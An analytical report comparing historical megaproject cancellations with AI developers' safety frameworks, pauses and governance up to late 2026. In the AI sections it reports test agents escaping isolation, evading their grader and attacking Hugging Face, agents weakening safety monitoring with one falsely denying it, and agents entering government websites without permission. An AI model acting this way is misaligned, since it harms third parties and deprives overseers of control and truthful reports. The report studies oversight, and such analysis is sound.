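A rough calculation shows why a company might not ground its aircraft voluntarily. The FAA estimated 15 crashes in a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over 30 to 45 years. About 350 were flying by early 2019, so on that estimate the chance of a second crash during a five-month wait for new software was between 1% and 1.5%. If a crash cost Boeing $20 billion, the expected loss was $200 million to $300 million. The eventual grounding cost Boeing about $1 billion a month, or about $5 billion over five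 months. A voluntary grounding might have been much cheaper, but even at a tenth of that price it would have looked worse for shareholders than continuing to fly. The calculation leaves out the value of passengers' lives, and it relies on an estimate that proved far too low, since the second crash came in less than five months. Investors were no more alarmed than managers, and Boeing's share price reached a record on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash.

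Financial pressure works better on faults that interrupt sales, which is probably why the reactors that utilities sold to independent companies ran more reliably afterwards. It is weak against a rare disaster when continuing is profitable every month until the disaster happens. State ownership did not solve this problem, since NASA's managers had no shareholders and also flew with faults they knew about. Boeing eventually chose to halt 737 production in January 2020, but by then the aircraft had been grounded for ten months and Boeing had about 400 finished ones it could not deliver.

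## Why megaprojects were cancelled, and how often safety was the reason

Airlines flew the 737 MAX again after regulators grounded it for 20 months, but some large projects never resumed. Between 1971 and 1993, the United States abandoned a supersonic airliner, a new type of reactor, several nuclear power stations and the largest scientific machine it had ever started to build, and the Soviet Union abandoned its Moon rocket. Critics had called some of these projects dangerous, but the deciding reason was usually money.

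### Flyvbjerg's data on cost and delay

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish professor who studies project management, has collected the planned and actual results of more than 16,000 government and business projects. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their promoters had promised.

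Those figures cover many projects that are far smaller than a megaproject. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, analysed the 11,011 projects with comparable cost data, and almost half of them were computing projects. They compared each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the final decision to invest. The averages differ enormously between types:

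| Type of project | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% |
| Computing | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2024) reports that only 3% of the 196 nuclear plants in its database finished on or under budget. The true record may be worse, because organisations that keep and share good records are probably better run than most.

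Businesses misjudge costs as often as governments do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023). *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004) compares owners more directly, but it could identify the owners of only 15 bridges and tunnels. On average, the four private projects ran 34% over budget, the eight under ordinary public ownership 23%, and the three that belonged to state-owned companies 110%. The gap between the first two groups could easily be chance. The researchers suspected that state-owned companies did worst because they escaped both the public scrutiny that ministries face and the competition that private firms face. A government that bought an AI company and left it to run as a company might create the same problem, though three cases are too few to establish that.

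A late or costly project is not necessarily unsafe, since engineers may finish late because they took the time to fix a dangerous fault, when ignoring it might have let them finish on time. Flyvbjerg's cost measure also excludes abandoned projects, because it runs until a project enters use. He thinks megaprojects are hard to abandon. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he describes how early commitment locks sponsors in, and quotes a description of megaprojects as "easy to begin and difficult and expensive to stop". Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, even recommended using this as a tactic, by digging a hole so big that the government has to find the money to fill it.

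### Three projects that Congress ended

In 1963 President Kennedy announced a programme to build a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract, and taxpayers covered 90% of the cost. By 1967 the estimated weight had grown from 450,000 to 675,000 pounds, which threatened the aircraft's range and would have made its sonic boom louder. According to HistoryNet, the boom had already led lawmakers to bar the airliner from supersonic flight over American land, which left fewer routes where its speed would be useful.

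*The Great Boomdoggle*, a history of the opposition, argues that the sonic boom was the key to the supersonic airliner's defeat. Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert, campaigned against it almost alone in the early 1960s. The Harvard physicist William Shurcliff then organised a citizens' league, and a national coalition took its opposition to Congress in 1970. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House committee that the exhaust could thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. The chemist Harold Johnston published a stronger version of the ozone argument that August, calculating that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust would destroy ozone, but it came too late to affect the decision.

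By then the House had rejected further funding for the SST by 215 votes to 204, according to *Senate Defeats SST*, a report in the Harvard student newspaper. The Senate did the same a week later by 51 to 46, despite pressure from President Nixon. Time's *How the SST Died* lists the main objections as the multibillion-dollar gamble, the poor use of public money and the danger to the environment. The government had spent about $860 million, and expected the total to reach $1.1 billion once it settled its contracts. *Supersonic flight*, a New Zealand newspaper article of the time, described economists and ecologists as united for once. Nixon tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37, as The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported.

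Environmental objections probably could not have stopped the airliner alone. But the project would have survived the March House vote if six members had switched sides, so concerns about noise and ozone may have made the difference.

Congress ended the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee because of its cost, after President Carter had failed to cancel it over the risk of weapons proliferation. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in the form of plutonium, which can also go into bombs. Carter tried to cancel the project in 1977 because he feared that other countries would follow the American example and spread weapons material, but Congress kept funding it throughout his term. President Reagan supported the reactor, but the Senate ended it by 56 votes to 40 on 26 October 1983. By then the estimated cost had risen from about $400 million to more than $3 billion, the utilities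 had capped their own share, and uranium was so cheap that nobody needed a breeder soon. Environmental groups had also warned of accidents in the reactor's sodium-cooled core, but they won only after taxpayers' groups joined them.

Safety played no part in the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider. Physicists planned an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, more than three times the length of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 1989 the House voted for construction by 331 to 92. The estimated cost rose from a little over $4 billion to $8.25 billion in 1991, and in June 1993 GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put it above $11 billion. Congress's annual limits on funding had stretched the schedule and added between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion to the cost.

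The Senate voted 57 to 42 on 30 September 1993 to keep the collider, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296*. The House voted 282 to 143 on 19 October to end it, as AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reported, and negotiators from both chambers agreed to do so two days later. Congress had spent about $2 billion, and the project was one-fifth complete. President Clinton signed the bill with regret, and $640 million that supporters had wanted for construction went to closing the project down, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993).

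A week after the decision to cancel the collider, the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) listed nine explanations, none of which concerned safety. They included rising costs, the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping, a lack of foreign money and a large class of new members of Congress who had promised to cut spending. A leading opponent called the collider good science that the country could not afford. The space station had many of the same problems, but it survived because it supported more jobs in more places.

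Eighteen months before Congress cancelled the collider, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) predicted that the more Congress spent on the project, the more likely it was to continue. This is Flyvbjerg's lock-in argument, and it was wrong in this case. A legislature that votes on a project's funding every year can still cancel it after spending $2 billion.

### Why a consortium is harder to cancel

The cost of CERN's collider also rose, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, but the project survived. The historian Michael Riordan (2016) attributes this partly to CERN's Council, where representatives of European ministries dealt with a large overrun in 2001 among themselves, usually by consensus. No parliament could summon CERN's director or vote each year on whether to continue. Riordan concludes that the American Superconducting Super Collider was too big for any single nation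 to pursue mainly on its own.

In 1964, a new British government wanted to withdraw from Concorde, the supersonic airliner Britain was building with France. But the treaty had no cancellation clause, and the government's lawyers warned that France could sue. Concorde entered service in 1976 despite objections about noise and ozone similar to those American campaigners had raised. Arrangements that protect a joint project from sudden budget cuts also make it harder for a partner to withdraw on safety grounds.

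Fear of cancellation can affect how people inside a project think about danger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fears about CERN's collider, observes that the only catastrophe all particle physicists take seriously is the loss of a project, and cites the Super Collider as the most painful example. Scientists who have seen one vote end thousands of careers have a reason not to give politicians another argument for cancelling a project.

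### The Soviet Moon rocket

The N1, the rocket meant to take Soviet cosmonauts to the Moon, was a secret state project. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, rejected the toxic propellants favored by Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine builder, partly because he thought them too dangerous for a crewed rocket. Glushko refused to build engines for other propellants, so Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines. The rocket engines it built were smaller, so the first stage needed 30 of them.

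Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, wanted a stand on which engineers could fire the complete first stage on the ground. Korolev refused, to save time and money, so the first full test of the stage was a launch. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, always without a crew, and failed each time while the first stage was firing. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.

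In May 1974 Soviet leaders put Glushko in charge of the design bureau that Korolev had led until his death in 1966. Glushko suspended the N1 at once, although two more rockets were almost ready to fly, and the project formally ended in 1976, after the state had spent roughly 2.4 billion roubles on the rocket. Apollo still had its goal after the fire, but the N1 lost its purpose when Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, and Glushko had opposed its design from the start. Repeated failures contributed to the cancellation, but there is little sign that danger to future crews decided it. The Soviet government did not admit that the programme had existed until 1989, so no outsider could have pressed for either the test stand or the cancellation.

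### Two utilities and their reactors

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities in Washington State, started building five reactors. Their estimated total cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion, and in January 1982 the consortium cancelled the fourth and fifth. It had paid for those two with bonds, and 88 utilities had promised to repay the bondholders even if the reactors never ran. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had lacked the legal power to make that promise. Weeks later the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion, the largest American municipal bond default at the time. It finished only one of the five.

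Nobody had judged the cancelled reactors unsafe. Poor management, high interest rates and weaker demand for electricity were the main reasons they were cancelled. Federal safety requirements, which grew after Three Mile Island, also forced builders to redo finished work. Investors could have stopped construction years earlier by refusing to lend, but as long as they trusted the utilities to repay them, they had no reason to ask how well it was going.

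Safety counted most in the cancellation of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company, a private utility, finished the reactor in 1984, and it eventually cost about $6 billion. The federal emergency-planning rules written after Three Mile Island covered the area within about ten miles of a plant. Long Island is narrow, and people east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the reactor to get away. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in any plan. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

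The company then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct the traffic. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant without local government's help, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence. The company never used the licence, because it had agreed to give up the plant in return for the state's permission to raise electricity prices. Shoreham had run only in low-power tests, and customers paid most of its cost.

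The county had no power to close a reactor, but it withheld its cooperation, which the licence then required, much as a worried member of a consortium might withhold its vote for a launch. When the federal government removed that requirement, the state still controlled the company's prices. Supporters of the plant objected that the NRC had found it safe, and that Long Island kept burning oil and gas, whose pollution also harms people. Local officials were also responding to voters angry about their electricity bills. Even so, the reactor would almost certainly have opened without the dispute over evacuation.

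### How safety costs and budgets affect each other

A safety rule can end a project without anyone deciding that the project is unsafe. Suppose a half-built reactor needs another $900 million and will be worth $1 billion once it runs. The owner should finish it, however much it has already spent. Then a regulator requires new equipment that costs $50 million and takes a year to install, and the delay costs a further $100 million in wages and lost income. Finishing now costs $1.05 billion, so the owner cancels. The records will show a cancellation for cost, although a safety rule caused it and two-thirds of the extra cost came from the delay.

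In a study of 101 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that each additional year between the decision to build and the opening was associated with a cost overrun 4.64 percentage points larger. That is about $46 million on a $1 billion project, before interest. Duration explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns, and some projects were probably slow because they were already in trouble. For AI developers, the cost of waiting may be much higher than the cost of a safety test. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 come to roughly $4 billion a month, though the company could use the chips for other work during a pause.

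Cost pressure can also lead projects to cut safety work. When the Super Collider's cost rose, the Energy Department planned to stay within its budget by eliminating, reducing or deferring components, according to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule*. Those cuts would have limited the machine's usefulness to physicists, not its safety. Korolev's decision to skip the N1's test stand was a more dangerous cut. Tests and backup systems are tempting to cut because a project can look complete without them.

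Congress has tried to make cancellation automatic for weapons programmes that go far over budget. The Nunn–McCurdy law of the early 1980s requires the Defense Department to end a programme if its cost per unit rises more than 50% above the original estimate, unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential. Congress usually accepts the certification, and the law has seldom ended a programme. A rule that halted AI training at a fixed level of danger would have the same weakness if an official who wanted the model could exempt it.

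### Who could cancel

| Project | Who raised a danger | Who could cancel | Did they answer for the schedule? | What forced the end | Part that safety played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Scientists and citizens' groups | Legislature | No | Close votes on cost, need and noise | One argument among several |
| N1 rocket, 1974 | The deputy for testing | Project leadership and the state | Yes | Failed launches, a lost race and a new manager | Not a cause |
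| Washington reactors 4 and 5, 1982 | Federal regulators, through general rules | Member utilities and investors | Utilities did, investors did not | Rising costs | Indirect, through cost |
| Clinch River, 1983 | President Carter and environmental groups | Legislature | No | A Senate vote on cost | One argument among several |
| Shoreham, 1989 | Residents and the county | Local and state government; the owner | Governments did not, the owner did | Refusal to plan an evacuation, and the owner's need for money | Main cause |
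| Super Collider, 1993 | Nobody prominent | Legislature | No | A House vote on cost | Absent |

Congress could end three of these projects, but it has no comparable power over a privately financed AI company. It can regulate the company or stop buying from it, but it cannot deny the company next year's budget. Investors can withhold funding, and the Washington default suggests they would watch for a failure to repay. A government-run AI project would depend on annual votes, as the Super Collider did, unless officials hid its budget, as they did with the Manhattan Project.

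Safety was the main cause in only one of the six cases, but these cases can't show how often megaprojects are cancelled for safety reasons. They are famous projects chosen because they were expensive and well documented, which tends to overstate the role of money. Safety was not the main cause in a larger group of cancellations either. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered, dozens of them before Three Mile Island, mostly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

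The list also leaves out projects that stopped too early to become famous. In 1962 the utility Consolidated Edison proposed a large reactor, expected to cost $175 million, in Queens, New York City. Residents and the city opposed it, and the Atomic Energy Commission doubted that the site was safe. The company withdrew the plan in 1964, before construction began.

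## How AI companies have slowed or stopped their own work

Most decisions to slow down AI development have come from the companies, under rules they wrote and can change. This is because no federal law specifies when a developer must stop training a model, and Congress does not vote on AI companies' budgets the way it voted on the Super Collider's.

### Safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and list the safeguards a model needs at that threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

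Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The two sets of measures differ most for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic thinks every developer of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed thieves could not steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company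 itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish risk reports.

Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, the combined gain is 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at double the pace. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

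What the company must do at that threshold depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic leads, and no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at or near the threshold have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
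| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No required delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one |

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Gan's racing model gives this some support, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Anthropic's policy also requires a delay mainly when the company would lose little by waiting. It requires none when a rival is close and careless, although such rivals do the most to erode safety in the racing models.

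Other companies have similar clauses. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

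Companies can also narrow a safeguard as a threshold approaches. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An earlier draft of the prospectus had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the assessment covered a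 single model, while the prospectus covered the company's overall pace. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

### Who inside the company can refuse

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to proceed. The chief executive is also responsible for the schedule. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must both approve the decision in advance if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks.

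The trust's main power is to elect directors, and under the design Anthropic published in 2023, it would eventually elect a majority of them. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticism, but they cannot stop a release. The safety board that reviews the nuclear weapons laboratories has much the same limits.

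OpenAI once had a formally stronger arrangement, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

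The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop work for safety reasons. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. But the crisis showed that a board's legal power has little effect if staff and investors can take the company's value elsewhere.

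OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the restructuring, obtained two safeguards. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does not sit on the committee. The committee's authority is formally independent of management, but its members still depend on management for most of their information.

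### Delays the companies chose

AI companies sometimes held back their models voluntarily before they had safety frameworks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the commercial race. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas.

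The longest delay in 2026 was to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had the first of them in February but did not release any generally until June. From early April, it gave access to about fifty organisations working on cyber defence. The public version released in June passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and only selected defenders received a version with some safeguards lifted.

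In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI that the company had probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Amodei was defending his record, and outsiders cannot check how long the lead was. The delay gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. By October, Anthropic judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software. The June withdrawal of both models was involuntary, since it followed a government order.

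OpenAI's best-known pause came in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. The pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for the newest models it intended to release. Some of that work resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

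OpenAI was also careful because it thought that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework, which brings stricter internal requirements. It built a system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which makes the safeguard tempting to cut when chips are scarce.

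Some observers suspected that OpenAI was citing safety to hide a disappointing training run. The company had just lost $12.3 billion in a quarter, and investors were unhappy that Anthropic was growing faster. Outsiders cannot tell a cautious company from one whose training run failed.

A month later OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had not yet balanced that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement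 came a day before AI executives were due at the White House, which may have affected its timing but does not explain the researchers' concerns.

In its most recent delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is the only delay in this group that did not follow an incident or a worrying test. Amodei said the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment, so that the model would more reliably behave as its developers intend.

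| | Mythos models, February–June 2026 | OpenAI training, August 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic pretraining, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | The company | An outside victim and the company's own tests | The company's researchers | The company's leaders |
| Who had the power to stop | Management | Management | Management; the nonprofit's safety committee | Management |
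| Did they answer for the schedule? | Yes | Yes | Management did | Yes |
| What happened to the work | Public release delayed four months | Some training delayed two weeks, the largest run longer | Release delayed | Delayed at least six weeks |
| What forced the outcome | The model's skill at cyberattacks | A security breach | Staff concerns, soon after new disclosures | No known incident |

These companies acted on warnings without waiting for deaths, unlike NASA or Boeing. Their pauses were also much shorter. Crewed Apollo flights and the 737 MAX were each grounded for 20 months.

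### Incidents in which the work went on

The breach that led to OpenAI's August pause happened in July, during an internal test of cyber skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents, copies of a model working on their own, were supposed to be isolated from each other. They found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to get around the software grading them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own test.

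OpenAI's managers could have ended the test at any moment, but they did not because nobody at the company had noticed the breach. The August training pause probably began about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May and June. ABC News reported two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied it. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in July. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation.

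Publishing these cases counts in the companies' favour, since the weapons laboratories hid far worse for decades. But the companies disclosed them weeks or months after the events, and they choose what to publish. The number of published incidents therefore reflects a company's openness as well as the danger, and a company that has published none may be looking less hard for them.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

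The largest count of stops comes from *The Law of Stop* (2026), by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, following a protocol fixed in advance. Perez kept 1,213 of them, and in about 970 (roughly 80%), nobody stopped the system.

In cases where a stop had been possible, Perez also found that the main thing missing for informational, economic and societal harms was the legal or institutional authority to intervene, while for physical harms and systems that act on their own it was the technical means. Giving a regulator the power to halt AI agents would therefore not be enough if copies kept running elsewhere. Of 40 laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found only seven with binding requirements on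 stopping, and none that fully covered how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve and when work may resume.

According to Perez, a working stop also needs agreement on what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Even a simple switch can fail if nobody is prepared to use it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and he died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was allowed to use.

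Machine coding made a study of this size practical, and using models from two laboratories reduces the chance that one model's quirks drive the result. But models trained on much the same text can misread a text in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a trained lawyer.

The 80% figure also doesn't measure how often developers stop dangerous work, because such a database includes only harms that have already happened and been reported. Suppose that 1,000 AI projects become dangerous and their developers halt 600 before anyone is hurt. The other 400 cause harm, and somebody then stops 80 of them. Nobody stopped 80% of the projects in the database, but that is only 32% of all the dangerous projects. If companies keep incidents secret, the figure can instead understate the share of dangerous projects that nobody stops.

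### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind were among the signers.

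The statement rested on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and governments should have the option of slowing it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found good evidence for rapid progress towards automation but only qualitative arguments for the other two claims. It also called "pacing" vague and proposed a definition. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are too risky, then encourage companies doing that research to move people and computing power to safety work or to applying existing models. Under that definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

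In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the July breach suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He rejected calls for a pause in 2023 as premature because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but he thought an extra year or two would now be very useful.

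He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

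Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the call as gaining support among the largest AI companies. Each company could support a collective slowdown without giving up much, because none had to slow down until the others did.

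Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but generally lets a company slow down by itself, so the plaintiffs have to show that the leaders' statements were more than separate opinions. Even if the suit fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against joint commitments. Each delay that OpenAI or Anthropic announced after the suit was the company's own decision.

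### What the companies had done by December

Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. By then the White House had recommended similar steps across the industry, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The companies had still not agreed on a common limit to the pace of development.

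Anthropic had also acted alone. Besides delaying pretraining, it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training a model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The limit is loose, since 14-day waits alone would allow 26 generations of models a year.

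The pretraining delay is the greater sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic was also selling its shares to the public for the first time that month, which gives a company unusually strong reasons to promise growth. But it had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay, so the pause on new releases came at a convenient point in its release cycle.

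Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The two disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take, which nobody has measured.

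Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company stays at the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, other employers take an interest in that practice. He also concedes that leading the field speeds up the field as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks the practices being copied are still badly inadequate and don't justify the extra speed.

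Readers of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could probably settle the question, since their job includes verifying a company's commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors can call on a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic's evaluators work there because the company invited them.

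## Government as regulator, customer and builder of frontier AI

The evaluators Anthropic invited have no legal power over the company, but the US government does. In June 2026 it used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours. The government also buys AI for its armed forces, runs an AI programme for science, and has debated owning shares in the developers. Each role gives officials a different reason to want a model held back, released sooner or freed from restrictions.

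### An order that creates no licence

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that developers share safety tests with the government. The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos models showed how well AI could break into software. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for the testing. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

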